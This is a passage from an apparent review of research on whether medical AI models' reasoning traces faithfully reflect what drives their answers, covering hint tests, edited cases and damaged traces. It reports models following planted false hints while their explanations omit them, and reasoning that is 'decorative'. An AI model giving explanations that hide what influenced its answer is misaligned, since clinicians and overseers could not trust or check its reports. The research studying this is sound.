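If the typical path goes from examination to features to diagnosis and one trace skips features, that trace's similarity to the typical path is 2/3. Path consistency is the average similarity over all traces and tasks.

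Among 18 models, path consistency ranged from 65.4% for GPT-5, which often skipped steps, to 85.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 51.1% of the questions correctly when it reasoned step by step. Path consistency does not measure what the steps contain, so a trace that describes clear lungs and then diagnoses pneumonia follows the same path as a sound one.

The benchmark measures impact as accuracy with step-by-step reasoning minus accuracy when the model answers directly. The impact was negative for 15 of the 18 models, though five of the drops were under one percentage point. It ranged from −7.9 points for Lingshu-7B, a medical model, to +4.5 for Qwen3-VL-Thinking-8B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models lose visual detail when they put an image into words, and that later steps build on early mistakes. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*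 (2025) reports a similar drop on text tasks, with larger losses for weaker models.

Impact does not measure faithfulness. If reasoning corrects 100 wrong answers and makes 100 right ones wrong, the impact is zero even though the reasoning changed 200 answers. The direct condition may also include hidden reasoning. Asking GPT-5 for its steps lengthened its response time by only 10%, possibly because it reasons internally either way.

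### Tests with hints

In a hint test, researchers add a suggestion to the input and check whether the model follows it and whether the output discloses this. In April 2026, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (*RadAgent*) ran such a test on chest CT scans. RadAgent gets a draft report from another model, CT-Chat, then works through a diagnostic checklist with ten tools, including a disease classifier and organ segmentation, and records each step.

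For each of 1,000 scans, the team chose one condition at random and ran both systems without a hint, with a correct hint and with a false one. For a scan without calcified arteries, the false hint was "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification." They defined two measures:

robustness = findings still right after a false hint / findings right without a hint

faithfulness = changes that follow a hint and acknowledge it / all changes that follow a hint

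| System | Robustness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RadAgent | 83.7% | 37.0% |
| CT-Chat | 58.9% | 0.0% |

The robustness result is good evidence that RadAgent's process helps it resist false suggestions. The faithfulness comparison is less informative because CT-Chat produces only a report, and radiologists don't normally mention in a report that somebody suggested a finding. CT-Chat's score of zero may therefore reflect the format as much as the model. RadAgent records its steps, but in 63% of the changes that followed a hint, its output didn't acknowledge the hint.

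A language model labelled whether each output acknowledged the hint, and a second model's labels matched on 91% of a sample of RadAgent's cases. Because of these labelling errors, Roschewitz and colleagues treat the faithfulness scores as upper bounds. But the true figure could also be higher, because RadAgent's output varies from run to run. Some changes that matched a hint probably had nothing to do with it, and the formula counts them as unacknowledged.

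General chatbots also often follow wrong hints. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "The correct answer is option B" to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the suggested option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of its explanations, while the other two almost never did.

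Faithfulness also depends on the kind of hint. In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 1,804 questions with seven kinds of misleading hint. Average faithfulness fell below 10% when the hint was hidden in structured data or presented as the model's own earlier answer. Hints framed as clinical guidelines did little damage. QwQ-32B's faithfulness reached 84%, while GPT-4o's was only 20% to 30%.

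Their printed formula for faithfulness can't be exactly what they calculated. It divides acknowledged switches by all hinted questions, so QwQ-32B could score 84% only by following at least 84% of the hints, but it resisted hints better than average. They presumably divided by the number of switches, as the RadAgent team did.

Results also depend on which part of the output researchers read. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), the open model OSS-120B failed to mention the misleading context in 863 of its 1,401 final responses, but in only 29 of its traces. GPT-5.4 left it out of 628 of 976 final responses. A clinician who sees only the final response would usually miss an influence that the trace might reveal.

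Admitting a hint is also a narrow kind of faithfulness, a distinction that *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models in general, takes from earlier work. A model could mention every planted hint and still misdescribe how it weighs ordinary symptoms. A model that admits a hint can also reason badly. "The user suspects calcification, so I report calcification" may be a faithful account of the model's reasoning, but it is a poor way to read a scan.

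Such an admission does not raise a report's RaTEScore. If the hint isn't in the reference report, the sentence admitting its use either leaves the score unchanged or adds entities that may lower it.

### Changing the case or the reasoning

Researchers can also alter a clinical detail and check whether the reasoning trace reflects the change. Xu, Gao and colleagues (*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, 2026) edited medical exam questions by negating a symptom, reversing its severity or changing the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of cases, averaged over 11 open models, the trace didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

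The unchanged answers are not in themselves a fault, since two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The evidence therefore has to come from the traces, though even a sound trace may leave out a detail that makes no difference. Some failures are clearer, as when Llama-3.1-8B kept reasoning about acute mountain sickness after the team had changed "acute" to "chronic".

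Xu and colleagues also damaged the traces, for example by deleting or reordering steps, and let the models continue from there. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points for 11 of 14 models. They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than saying that the reasoning misdescribes what drives the answer.

Removing single steps gives similar results. Afolabi and colleagues found that about 10% of removals changed the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that at most 15% of Claude Opus's steps were necessary on any of six tasks, compared with 48% of Grok-4's on medical questions. But a step can matter even if removing it doesn't change the answer. If consolidation and air bronchograms each support pneumonia, removing either may leave the diagnosis unchanged.

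How a test presents altered reasoning can reverse its conclusion about whether a model's answer follows from that reasoning. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning about a radiology image, then checked whether the answer changed to the one the edited text implied. LLaVA-Med's answer did so 33.3% of the time when they presented the text as outside evidence, and 73.5% of the time when they inserted it as the model's own preceding words. The difference was smaller for MedGemma (55.9% and 61.6%).

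These higher figures don't necessarily contradict the findings of Xu and colleagues. Bhowal and colleagues made the models answer immediately after the altered text, with no chance to correct it. The traces were also short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. One of them, "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image", nearly answers a yes-or-no question about heart size. A model that follows such a sentence is closer to copying an answer than to drawing a conclusion from several findings.

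Removing the image tests whether a model's findings depend on it at all. Sharma and colleagues did this for 300 chest X-rays, so any abnormality a model reported was invented. Their own model reported findings 4% of the time, the lowest rate among the models they compared. MedGemma followed the altered text 12.4 percentage points more often when Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with a grey square.

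When Bhowal and colleagues presented the altered text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed a swap of left and right 3.4% of the time and MedGemma 26.3%, less often than either model followed any other kind of clinical change. When they inserted the text as the model's own words, the rates rose to 17.2% and 47.4%, still well below the 86.0% and 74.3% for edits that added or removed a finding. A trace could therefore name the correct lung while the answer names the wrong one. RaTEScore would barely reflect this difference because it deducts little for a wrong side.
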